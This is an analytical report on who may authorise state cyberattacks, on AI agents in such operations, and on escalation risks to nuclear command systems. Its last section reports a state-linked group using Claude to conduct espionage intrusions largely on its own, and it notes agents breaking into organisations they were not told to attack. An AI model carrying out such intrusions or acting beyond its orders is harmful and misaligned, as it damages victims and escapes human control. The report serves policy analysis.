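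Written rules also matter only as far as people follow them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials in charge of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten said their projects' requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The principles are also weaker than Directive 3000.09, because they come from a 2021 memo that is not strictly binding. But the office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts, and the Pentagon did not expect to fill the rest.

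### Who may order an American cyberattack

For six years, US policy on the most serious cyberattacks was stricter than Sisson's proposal. President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) in October 2012, and it leaked the next year. It required the president's specific approval for any cyberattack that would have "significant consequences", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Cyber War Details Revealed*. The text published by the National Security Archive defines these as loss of life, significant damage to property, serious economic impact, serious harm to US foreign policy, or significant "responsive actions" against the United States. An attack that blacked out a Chinese city or cut the Chinese government's link to its missiles would surely have needed that approval.

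PPD-20 thus sorted attacks by their consequences and did not need a list of protected systems. But somebody had to predict those consequences first, and planners who wrongly expected a minor effect could have gone ahead without asking the president. PPD-20 defined offensive operations broadly, to include activities meant to "enable" effects as well as produce them, which seems to cover pre-positioning.

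Trump rescinded PPD-20 in August 2018, as CyberScoop's *PPD-20 elimination opens arguments over how U.S. should conduct offensive hacking operations* reported. Critics had said that its elaborate interagency consultations delayed operations needlessly, while its defenders valued them as a way to think through the repercussions of an attack. Its replacement, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), is classified. The Congressional Research Service reports only that Trump delegated additional authority over certain military cyber operations to the secretary of defence. According to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*, the Pentagon and US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's cyber operations, could then initiate some operations without White House approval.

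It is not public whether NSPM-13 still reserves any attacks for the president. A commander probably couldn't order an attack on Russia's nuclear command system without asking the president, but custom and common sense may be the only things that prevent it. The US Code, as published by GovInfo, directs the secretary to conduct cyber operations "when appropriately authorized to do so" but doesn't specify who must authorise them. In 2018 Congress also declared that secret military cyber operations are a traditional military activity. This exempted them from the covert action rule, which requires the president to personally sign a written finding before, for example, the CIA secretly sabotages a foreign power plant. Congress later required notice of the authority that presidents delegate to the secretary, according to a note in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019).

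The Biden administration reviewed NSPM-13, and in December 2025 the second Trump administration was planning to re-examine it, according to Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*. Neither administration published the result. Presidents do not have to publish such directives, and EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* criticizes this secrecy for hindering public debate. The secrecy is also a problem for Sisson's rule, because China cannot know which American must approve an attack on Chinese infrastructure.

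NSPM-13 delegated decisions to people of lower rank. WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says* quotes a White House official who praised the new system for giving more authority to "the people who need to actually make those decisions". Delegating to a machine is different. A colonel with authority to approve attacks has a legal duty to refuse unlawful ones, can call a superior when something looks odd, and can go to prison for exceeding orders. None of this is true of an AI agent. Thousands of copies of an agent could also act at once, whereas a colonel can approve only so many attacks in a day.

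However, letting lower-ranking officers approve attacks makes it easier to delegate the decision to machines. When only the president could approve a serious attack, no one else could have handed that decision to a machine. If a colonel can approve an attack, the colonel may also be able to release an AI agent with broad instructions, which Sisson's rule would allow and no directive on autonomous weapons covers.

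In March 2026 the White House published a cyber strategy that pledged to adopt AI agents "in ways that securely scale network defense and disruption". Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* interprets this as a shift toward using them for offence as well as defence. "Disruption" could mean anything from taking down a criminal's server to attacking a foreign ministry, and only the word "securely" hints at a limit. The article recommends that high-risk operations by highly autonomous agents require executive-level approval and a written risk assessment, as covert action does, and that states promise never to use such agents against nuclear command, control and communications systems. Members of Congress have been more concerned with AI in ordinary warfare. In June 2026, after the war with Iran, some of them sought controls on software that helps plan strikes, according to Air & Space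 Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

The clearest public rule about who must approve an American cyber operation applies to private companies. On 12 August 2026 Trump authorised vetted companies, under government control, to hack foreign criminal groups. Two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must approve each operation in writing, according to Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (2026). They cannot approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or one that would amount to a use of force under international law. The law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* notes that this process resembles the one in NSPM-13 in many respects, so it may indicate how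 that classified process works.

The companies also need written approval for secret surveillance, including surveillance that prepares a later attack. So a government can require a human decision before anyone enters a network, at least when it does not trust the people entering it. But the approval covers an operation, and a company could presumably leave the steps within it to an AI agent. The targets are criminals, but their servers may be in Russia or China, and *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reports warnings about escalation and mistaken attribution.

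### Rules about nuclear command

Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the safeguards on nuclear weapons. These safeguards include checking that an order comes from the proper authority and requiring people to take positive action to carry out the president's decision. A 2023 bill would have gone further by banning spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

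Section 1638 covers only American weapons and American orders, so it does not apply to cyberattacks on another country's NC3. It is a statement of policy, with no penalty for ignoring it.

In late 2025, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. It urges nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and to publish policies to that effect. Almost 120 states voted in favour, fewer than ten voted against, and more than 40 abstained. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had already made much the same promise about its own weapons. The resolution is not binding, and it covers AI in a state's own command system, not attacks on another state's.

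In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile warning systems or related communications if it could create a risk of nuclear war. The two governments wanted the victim to ask before drawing conclusions, but they did not ban interference. The agreement still binds Russia, but China never joined it.

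### What China, Russia and Britain have published

China has published far less than the United States about who approves its cyberattacks. Its constitution puts the armed forces under the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and the military's Cyberspace Force has reported directly to that commission since a reorganisation in April 2024. This suggests central control, but doesn't show which operations need Xi's approval. Much Chinese hacking also takes place outside the armed forces. In March 2025 US prosecutors charged employees of a Chinese company, i-Soon, with breaking into networks on the orders of security agencies. The employees also allegedly did so at times on their own initiative, to sell what they found. If the charges are accurate, some intrusions begin without a government decision.

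Russia's defence ministry published a paper in 2011 on what its forces do in the "information space". The paper stresses legality and the prevention of conflict, and hardly mentions offensive operations, let alone who orders them.

Britain is more open. Its National Cyber Force, which soldiers and intelligence officers run jointly, said in 2023 that it works under the defence and foreign secretaries and within intelligence and surveillance law, and that ministers approve operations where required. It aims for operations that are "accountable, precise and calibrated". Calibration means judging an operation's effects and controlling how far they spread, which is hard to promise if an AI agent chooses the targets. But the force does not publish a threshold like PPD-20's, so outsiders cannot tell which attacks need a minister's prior approval.

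### International law in peacetime

Most of the cyberattacks at issue take place between countries that are not at war, and the most relevant rule for these is voluntary. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, agreed that a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that, contrary to its legal obligations, "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its service to the public. All UN members reaffirmed this norm by consensus in 2021.

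The word "intentionally" in the norm seems to exclude the accidents that worry Sisson, such as an agent exceeding its instructions. "Damages" leaves out pre-positioning, because an intruder who waits has not yet damaged anything. The norm covers attacks by people as well as machines, which makes it broader than a rule about human control, though its wording makes it narrower in another way. States have repeatedly broken it. Just Security's contributors still want governments to affirm explicitly that it applies to autonomous agents, which would at least stop a government from arguing that its software is exempt.

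States are also bound by the UN Charter, which forbids them to use force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. A cyberattack that killed people or wrecked a power station would probably count as force. Most lesser attacks would still violate the victim's sovereignty, though Britain doubts that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyberattack can break. These rules apply whether or not a human makes the decision to attack, so an unlawful cyberattack remains unlawful even if a president personally orders it.

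The law also holds a state responsible for what its officials do in their official role, even if they exceed their orders. An AI agent is a tool those officials use, so a government that releases one could hardly escape responsibility by arguing that the agent did something unintended. It would therefore be liable to pay for the damage afterward.

### The law of war

Once two states are at war, the law of armed conflict applies to their cyberattacks as it does to their other attacks. Its main rules for choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Attackers must distinguish military objectives from civilian ones and attack only the former. They must also take precautions to limit civilian harm. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. China,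 Russia and Britain are parties to the treaty. The United States is not, but it accepts these basic duties as customary law.

These rules protect critical infrastructure unevenly. A power station that supplies an air base may be a military objective even if it also supplies a town. The harm to the town then counts only in the proportionality test. Article 56 gives special protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if an attack could release water or radiation and cause severe civilian losses. Hospitals have their own strong protection, while banks, ports and ordinary power grids are covered only by the general rules.

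The law protects nuclear command systems less clearly than it protects dams, even though an attack on them could do more harm than an attack on any dam. They have no special protection, and because they serve a military purpose, they are lawful targets in war as long as the expected civilian harm is not excessive. A lawyer could argue that this harm must include deaths from a nuclear war that the attack might provoke, but it is unsettled whether an attacker has to count harm caused by the enemy's response.

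There is also a dispute over which cyber operations count as "attacks", since the treaty defines attacks as acts of violence. The best-known answer is in the *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding guide that international lawyers wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. Its second edition, published in 2017, treats an operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Most of the lawyers thought that stopping a system from working could count as damage, but they disagreed about how much repair the system would have to need. Under the narrower views, an AI agent that froze a country's payment system for a week without breaking any machine would not have carried out an attack, and most of the rules on attacks would not apply. The Red Cross takes a broader view and would count disabling a computer network as an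 attack.

### Whether the law requires a human decision

No treaty states that a human must decide on each attack. The closest text is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I (1977), which requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, choose means that limit civilian harm, and refrain from launching the attack if that harm would be excessive. The drafters clearly assumed that people would make these decisions.

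The Pentagon's law of war manual says that the rules bind people and that a weapon does not itself have to make legal judgments. A commander may therefore release an autonomous weapon if, from what the commander knows, the attack will be lawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, argues that judgments such as proportionality depend so much on circumstances that people must make them for the specific attack, and that users must be able to foresee what the weapon will do. Both positions require a person to make a legal judgment, but they differ on how long before the damage that person may make it and how detailed it must be.

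Suppose an officer tells an AI agent to disable one substation that supplies an air-defence base, and engineers have mapped the local grid and know that no hospital depends on it. The officer can verify the target and weigh the harm before releasing the agent, so on either view the attack may be lawful even though nobody approves the final step. If the officer instead tells the agent to find and disable whatever would most slow the enemy's mobilisation, the target might be a railway, a fuel company or a hospital's supplier. The officer would not have verified the target or weighed the harm, and it is hard to see how this could satisfy Article 57, even if the agent happened to pick a lawful target. The law requires a careful decision beforehand as well as a lawful result, and the wordings of September 2026 do not require that decision.

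The duty to stop an attack is less clear. Under the same article, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The wording doesn't specify who must notice this. A program that could reliably recognise a hospital's network and stop might be enough. If the attacker has set up the attack so that neither the program nor any person could notice, that seems like a way to evade the duty. NATO's cyber defence centre published a book on autonomous cyber capabilities in 2021, edited by Rain Liivoja and Ann Väljataga. Its contributors mostly try to fit such systems into existing law rather than propose new rules.

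Talks between states on autonomous weapons have come closest to requiring human decisions. In 2019 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on guiding principles, including that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principles are not binding, and they concern responsibility more than control, so a general can be responsible for an attack that a machine chose.

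Britain has made one promise similar to what the experts propose. When it ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it declined to give dams, dykes and nuclear power stations absolute protection, but declared that it would launch direct attacks on them only "on authorisation at a high level of command". The promise covers specific targets and roughly sets how senior the person authorising an attack must be, and Britain apparently thought its forces could tolerate the restriction. It could serve as a model for a rule on nuclear command systems, although Britain did not define "high level".

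### Who authorised recent attacks

Very little is public about who approved the state cyberattacks of 2025 and 2026. When US forces seized Venezuela's president in January 2026, Trump said the lights of Caracas had gone out because of "a certain expertise that we have", and the top US general credited Cyber Command with supporting the raid. Trump ordered the raid, but nobody has said publicly whether he also approved an attack on the city's electricity or left that decision to the defense secretary or a commander. The US military also used cyber operations in its war with Iran, which began in February 2026, and those approvals are secret too.

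Other governments reveal even less. In June 2025 a group called Predatory Sparrow, which many analysts link to Israel, said it had destroyed data at Iran's Bank Sepah. Israel has not acknowledged involvement. In December 2025 hackers attacked Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. Polish leaders blamed Russia, but investigators disagreed about which Russian agency was responsible. The security company ESET pointed to a military intelligence group, while Poland's cyber response team found links to a group associated with the domestic security service, the FSB. If experts with access to the damaged systems cannot establish which agency carried out an attack, they have little hope of learning which official approved it, or whether any official did.

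## How could a cyberattack on nuclear command systems lead to nuclear war?

The experts who disagreed about the attack in Poland could take their time, but a government that finds an intruder in its nuclear command system during a crisis may have to act on a guess about who sent it and why. No such discovery is known to have led to the use of nuclear weapons, so the argument that one could depends on reasoning, wargames and near misses of other kinds.

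Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, distinguishes three ways nuclear weapons might be used. A leader may use them deliberately, to gain an advantage or avoid defeat. A conventional war may escalate inadvertently, when one side's operations threaten the other's nuclear forces and the other responds with nuclear weapons, although neither side had planned this. Or a weapon may go off by accident, for example because a crew misunderstands an order. Cyberattacks could contribute to all three, but much of the research concerns inadvertent escalation.

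### From an intrusion to a nuclear alert

Suppose the United States and China are close to war over Taiwan, and Chinese technicians find foreign software in a network that helps command China's nuclear missiles. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), the nuclear policy expert James Acton explains how such a discovery could escalate the crisis.

The Americans may only have been spying. They would have a defensive reason to, since any government wants to know whether its opponent is preparing to launch. Access to the command network might also let them track China's mobile missiles continuously, which satellites in low orbit cannot do. But the technicians need time to work out what the software is for. Even if they establish that it can only copy data, the Americans could attack through the same entry point until the technicians find and close it. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*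 (2020) points out that the victim might strike first whether it has correctly detected preparations for an attack or mistaken spying for them.

American spying in China's nuclear command network could alarm the Chinese even if they recognised it as spying, because knowing where their missiles are would help the Americans destroy them. A country that finds an intruder in its network knows that at least some of its defences have failed, whereas it usually can't tell whether its camouflage has fooled a satellite.

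China's leaders would then have to consider whether they could still retaliate after an American attack. Acton expects a cyberattack to act as a "pause button" on a whole nuclear command system at best. He considers a "kill switch" fanciful, because nuclear-armed states have several ways to pass on an order and could improvise others. But a pause could give American missiles time to destroy some Chinese launchers, and missile defences could more easily stop a smaller, less coordinated retaliation. Beijing's belief that this might work matters more than its actual chance of success.

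Short of launching, frightened leaders could move mobile missiles out of their bases or threaten nuclear use. They could also give field officers authority to launch in case communications fail, or remove the electronic locks on warheads for fear that a hacker might jam them. Washington could easily mistake some of these steps for preparations to attack. Others make an unauthorised or mistaken launch more likely, since an officer with launch authority might take a communications failure for the start of a war. China might even use a nuclear weapon. Acton thinks a limited strike to frighten the Americans into backing down is more likely than an attempt to destroy their arsenal.

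A government might reach this point even if nobody had hacked its systems. A good cyberattack is hard to detect, so finding nothing is not very reassuring. If an ageing component failed during a crisis, its operators might blame hackers, especially if they would otherwise be blamed themselves. A false belief in a hidden cyberattack could also last much longer than a false alarm about missiles, which ends when no missiles arrive.

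### How a conventional attack could reach nuclear systems

In the Taiwan example, the Americans entered a nuclear network on purpose. Because of entanglement, an attacker could cause the same alarm without intending to. American early-warning satellites, for instance, detect nuclear missiles heading for the United States, but also help regional defences against conventional missiles. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton describes a war in which Russia attacks these satellites to help its conventional missiles reach targets in Europe. To the Americans, Russia would appear to be preparing a nuclear attack.

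Acton (2018) calls this "misinterpreted warning". It could affect even the United States, which is more confident than China or Russia that its weapons would survive, because the victim need not fear losing its whole arsenal. The 2018 review of US nuclear policy mentioned a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command and warning systems. A cyberattack on the satellites' data could therefore be as dangerous as a missile fired at the satellites.

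Malware can also spread from a conventional network to a nuclear one. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry both nuclear and conventional weapons, so the two kinds of network are likely to be connected somewhere. Military planners can estimate how often a bomb will miss and what stands near the target, but they know much less about what a foreign network connects to and usually can't test an attack on it in advance.

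A government may also blame the wrong country for an intrusion. In February 1998, as the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, hackers broke into its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, said that the government "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers in the United States, Canada and Israel. The mistake did not start a war, but it illustrates how readily a government in a crisis suspects the opponent it is already confronting.

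The damage an intruder could do depends on the network's structure. Schneider argues that a warning system with many different sensors can survive the loss of several, and can often detect false data from one of them. But only a few centres combine the data, and they increasingly serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An enemy that knew how to disable such a centre might be tempted to attack first. Schneider considers false data even more dangerous than a shutdown, because operators who discover some of it may stop trusting everything they see. These hypotheses come from network theory, not from studies of real attacks, but they suggest that a rule should protect the information leaders receive at least as firmly as the equipment that carries it.

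### Twenty-five minutes

A missile from Russia takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States. In that time, American officers have to detect it, judge whether the warning is real and consult the president, who may have to decide whether to launch land-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them. Lin explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that such a launch on warning could start a nuclear war by mistake if the warning is false.

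In November 1979, somebody loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer and caused a false alarm. The tape contained the data that sensors would produce in a real attack, so people could detect the error only by looking beyond that data. Lin thinks an AI given only the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack. An intruder who planted equally realistic data would create the same problem on purpose.

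In quiet times, a government that discovered an intruder could investigate for weeks, because the discovery does not itself impose a 25-minute deadline. The greatest danger is that a missile warning might follow soon after the discovery. Officers who know that someone has been inside the system would have reason to doubt the warning, but also reason to think that an enemy had been preparing for an attack.

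### Why secret access weakens deterrence

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) argues that a cyberattack the victim never discovers could be even more dangerous. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side knowing roughly what the other can do. A state can display its missiles without making them much less useful, because its enemies have no good defence against them. But hidden access to an enemy's network loses its value once the enemy discovers and blocks it, so a state can use that access but can't safely threaten to use it.

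One country could secretly gain the ability to block another's launch orders. The victim, unaware of this, might threaten nuclear retaliation and believe it could carry out the threat. The intruder would expect the threat to fail and refuse to back down. The victim, unable to see why its opponent was so calm, would assume it was bluffing and refuse to back down either. The victim might have compromised if it had known about the access, and the intruder might have compromised if it had never gained it. They could end up at war because they disagree about who is stronger and the intruder, which is better informed, can't reveal what it knows.

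According to documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained during the Cold War, a secret American programme called CANOPY WING aimed to disrupt Soviet military communications just before an attack, so that Moscow could not retaliate. Washington apparently could not use the programme to deter the Soviet Union without revealing it. Lindsay (2020) recounts in *Digital Strangelove* that the Soviets learned of it through a spy in NATO and changed their communications procedures.

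Gartzke and Lindsay are less worried than Acton about a victim finding an intruder. They accept that the victim might lash out, but think it might instead realise it is weaker than it had believed and compromise. The disagreement is about how frightened leaders behave, which theory alone can't settle.

A rule that only humans may initiate such attacks would not reduce this danger. A president who personally approved secret access to an enemy's nuclear command system would have an advantage the enemy didn't know about, and might take greater risks because of it. Lindsay accepts that governments may reasonably want such options in case deterrence fails, but warns that having them makes deterrence more likely to fail.

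### What 580 players did

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used a wargame to study how people respond to these pressures. They divided 580 players into 115 teams, mostly of four to six people. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional country in a dispute over territory with an equally strong nuclear-armed neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and took over the territory. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces, and the teams learned that it was considering using nuclear weapons first.

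The researchers randomly gave the teams different information about cyberattacks. Some learned that they had access to the enemy's NC3 and could probably use it to disable the enemy's ability to launch for an unknown length of time. Some learned that the enemy had the same access to theirs. Others learned both, or neither. The researchers then recorded whether each team used nuclear weapons, put its nuclear forces on alert, pre-delegated launch authority, automated it, or planned a campaign to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces.

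| What the team learned | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Attacked enemy NC3, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had access to the enemy's NC3 | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Both sides had access | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Only the enemy had access | 28% | Had no access | 0% |
| Neither side had access | 28% | Had no access | 0% |

Teams whose own systems were vulnerable used nuclear weapons only if they also had access to the enemy's system. If fear of a disabling cyberattack drove countries to strike first, these vulnerable teams should have used nuclear weapons most. Many of their players said their weakness had made them more cautious about nuclear weapons, partly because they doubted their own would work. This supports Gartzke and Lindsay's suggestion that a weakened country may hold back.

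Teams that could attack the enemy's NC3 were more aggressive. Players received the same warnings about uncertainty for their own access and the enemy's, but they tended to trust their own and play down the enemy's. In the second scenario, just over 30 per cent of the teams without access still planned to attack the enemy's NC3. Many players thought such a cyberattack was less likely to escalate than an air strike because it was hidden and deniable, yet it often accompanied riskier plans. Of the 43 teams that described a campaign against the enemy's nuclear forces in that scenario, 39 relied on the cyberattack, including 19 that combined it with other kinds of attack.

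The vulnerable teams' caution was also dangerous, because several tried to make retaliation certain by delegating launch authority or automating it. One team ordered lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to tell the enemy so. The game had no live opponent, so this threat was never tested. But most teams with access to the enemy's NC3 used that access in the second scenario. If one of them had faced the team with those standing orders and ignored its warning, a cyberattack that its planners considered fairly safe could have started a nuclear war.

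The percentages are based on small groups. With 115 teams split into four groups, 21 per cent represents only about six teams. The two countries in the game were identical, unlike the United States and China, and most players were not experts in nuclear weapons or cyber operations. The researchers deliberately made the access more powerful than a real attacker could normally expect, so the game may exaggerate how much real leaders would rely on it. The players also knew that their decisions could not start a real war.

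More importantly, the game did not test the situation that worries Acton most, in which a state finds an intruder in its NC3 during a crisis and must decide whether it is a spy, a saboteur or a stray program. Vulnerable teams simply learned from their intelligence services that the enemy could attack their NC3. The results are therefore decent evidence against the idea that vulnerability alone makes leaders strike first, but much weaker evidence about the effects of misunderstandings. They are also a reason to doubt that putting humans in charge will ensure restraint, since humans made every decision in the game.

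### Why cyberattacks have rarely escalated

People who study cyberattacks in general tend to be less worried than people who study nuclear stability. Schneider's review cites studies of large numbers of cyber incidents, cyber operations during conventional wars, wargames and survey experiments. These studies do not find that cyber operations make crises more violent, and in some cases the operations seem to calm them. No government treated even NotPetya as a reason for war. In The Record's *Wargames director Jackie Schneider*, Schneider says she has found that wargame players react completely differently to a hack of the electricity grid than to a physical attack.

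Several things could explain why cyberattacks rarely escalate. Their physical effects are usually limited and short-lived, and they seem to provoke less anger than bombs. They also take so much preparation that they are poorly suited to a quick response. Lonergan's *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* argues that secrecy also helps, because a government that can pretend not to know who attacked it has less need to retaliate at once. Governments may also prefer to keep good access for spying rather than lose it by attacking.

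This record probably doesn't tell us much about nuclear command systems. Schneider and colleagues turned to a wargame partly because there is no large set of cyberattacks on NC3 to study. Stuxnet is a poor substitute because Iran had no nuclear weapons. The record may also be reassuring because governments have avoided the most dangerous targets. If so, it is evidence that choosing targets cautiously works, but it can't show that attacks on the avoided targets would be equally safe.

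Some of the explanations also fail for NC3. An attack that causes no lasting damage can still frighten a victim who thinks that missiles will follow within the hour. Secrecy gives leaders time after an attack on a company, but in Gartzke and Lindsay's example it misleads them. Lonergan is generally sceptical about escalation but counts threats to NC3 among a few exceptions.

Other evidence is more comforting. Schneider notes that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, and the wargame's players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even after an invasion. Nuclear command systems may also be hard to break into. Three Russian experts, including a former general in the missile forces, have written that Russia's strategic command systems are isolated and probably safe from cyberattack. Russian specialists disagree, though, and another prominent scholar called cyber weapons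 "probably the most dangerous" of the new non-nuclear threats.

Leaders probably would not use nuclear weapons just because they found an intruder in their command systems. The danger is greater in a conventional war, when the victim has already lost satellites or launchers and has good reason to expect worse. A small probability of nuclear war is a much stronger reason for caution than the same probability of a blackout.

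### What changes when a machine decides

The record of restraint comes from attacks that people planned. AI agents could weaken that restraint even if leaders remained as cautious as before.

AI agents would probably lead to more attacks. An operation against a military system has usually required long preparation by scarce specialists, and agents could greatly reduce that work. With many more operations, the total risk could be much higher even if each one were as safe as before. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each operation has a one in 1,000 chance of accidentally reaching a system that nuclear forces also use. The chance of this happening at least once would be about 1 per cent across ten independent operations and about 63 per cent across 1,000.

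Agents also make the spread of an attack harder to predict. A planner can study fixed code before releasing it, but an agent may choose a route the planner never considered. If its task is to slow an enemy's supply convoys, the easiest way may be through a satellite link that also carries nuclear orders. The overconfidence in the wargame suggests that officials might trust an agent's precision too much. Lin gives the example of an AI authorized to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also supported nuclear forces, the victim could see the attack as a threat to its nuclear deterrent, even though neither side had put AI into its nuclear command system. A human planner could make the same mistake, but when people carry out an operation in stages, someone has a chance to catch it before it does damage.

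The newest possibility is an attack that no government chose. When a government orders an attack on a conventional network and the software spreads, the government can explain what it intended and try to stop the software. When an AI agent selects a nuclear command system by itself, the agent's own government may learn about the attack from the victim. That government could use a hotline to say it didn't order the attack, but a government that had ordered it would say the same. Criminals could also lose control of an agent, and the victim might blame a hostile state, as American officials blamed Iraq in 1998.

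One possible benefit is that a victim that knows agents can act outside their orders may wait before retaliating. Uncertainty made some of the wargame's players more careful. But a government that had ordered the attack could also blame an agent, so the benefit might not last.

There is still little evidence on how leaders would react to a cyberattack on nuclear command systems. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 in which experienced national security professionals received different information about how far a rival had adopted AI. The differences had no observable effect on their strategy. This suggests that a rival's use of AI does not by itself alarm decision-makers, but finding a rival's AI agent in a missile warning system is a very different situation from reading that the rival uses AI.

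### Three routes to a nuclear crisis

Researchers who study highly autonomous cyber agents describe three ways an attack could lead to a nuclear crisis, depending on what the agent hits. They rank these largely by whether governments would have time to calm the situation.

An attack on civilian systems such as banks or health care could be very disruptive, and agents could make it worse. But the victim's nuclear forces would be unaffected, and its leaders could investigate, complain, impose sanctions or retaliate in kind. The researchers think governments would probably resolve the crisis long before anyone considered nuclear weapons.

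An attack that physically damaged ports or power grids would be more serious. On this view, however, a government willing to order one would probably already be prepared for conventional war, so the attack would be more a sign of the coming war than its cause.

The researchers consider attacks on conventional military systems that are entangled with nuclear command systems the most dangerous. Cheap AI agents would encourage more operations against military networks, and because the agents are unpredictable, these operations would be more likely to affect nuclear systems. A country that noticed this during a crisis might believe that a disarming strike was about to begin, and might have to respond before anyone could explain what had happened.

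The ranking is convincing for attacks that governments order, but its reasoning about infrastructure is weaker when an AI agent acts alone. If an American agent blacked out a Chinese port city without orders, the United States might not be prepared for war. Chinese leaders could still conclude that nobody would do this unless they were prepared for war. They would have more time to ask what had happened than if they had lost contact with their submarines, so attacks on NC3 remain more dangerous, but the difference would be smaller if machines made the decisions.

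### Why one rule may not fit both

An intrusion into a nuclear command system can become dangerous when the victim discovers it, before anything stops working. A rule that covers only the start of an attack therefore applies too late. In 2020 Acton proposed that the US president should decide on any cyber interference, which he defined to include espionage, that would directly affect another country's nuclear forces or command systems. He also wanted governments to assure each other that only a head of state or government would approve cyber operations against such systems, including networks that also serve conventional forces.

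This is stricter than Sisson's proposal because it covers spying and specifies which human must decide. Acton also wanted the decision to involve analysts who understand how foreign leaders think, since the people who plan cyber operations are generally not trained to judge how threatening a victim will find them. The president should receive at least one alternative that leaves nuclear systems alone. But a president's approval would not make an intrusion less frightening to the victim, which strengthens the case for a total ban like Danzig's.

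Requiring a president to approve every intrusion into a power company or a bank would be much harder to justify than requiring it for nuclear command systems. Governments often spy on such organisations, and discovery seldom causes a crisis. The main reason to protect infrastructure is to prevent harm to civilians, so a rule should focus on the decision to cause damage. Whoever approves the damage should know which hospitals and homes depend on the system, and an AI agent should not be free to choose a different target. In a war, a minister or senior commander could reasonably give that approval.

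The two rules would overlap wherever nuclear forces depend on civilian services. For example, an attacker might cut the electricity to a centre that processes missile warnings. Schneider expects generators and other backups to keep the disruption short, so such an attack would mainly be useful just before a larger strike, and the victim could well take it as a sign that one was coming. Power and communications for nuclear command sites therefore belong under the stricter rule. But governments are unlikely to publish a list of the substations and cables their nuclear forces depend on, so a human or AI attacker with only a partial map of the grid may not know which rule applies.

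## What can AI systems do in such attacks without a person, and how do they fail?

AI agents have mapped foreign government networks and probed energy companies, although in the best-documented operations people chose the targets and aimed to steal information. In tests, agents have taken over simulated company networks without help. They have also broken into real organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

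### Operations against real targets

The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is still the most fully described case. A group the company attributes to the Chinese state used Claude to attack roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself. The estimate is based on the pace and volume of the requests, which peaked at several operations per second, too many for a person to direct one by one.

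This percentage measures how the work was divided, not who had authority over it. The operators chose the targets and approved moving from studying a network to breaking into it, using stolen passwords to go further, and the final selection of data to take. Claude worked alone between these decisions. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and testing a way into a network, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. In another, it worked through a database for two to six hours, and a human then reviewed the results for five to twenty minutes. If the group had wanted to disrupt these organisations instead of spying on them, the campaign would easily have met Sisson's rule, because humans started it and approved its main stages.

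The group also seems to have handed lasting access to other teams once it had the information it wanted. Dragos suspects the same division of labour in the Volt Typhoon case. An operator who approves an intrusion to gather information may therefore also be giving access to a team with other plans.

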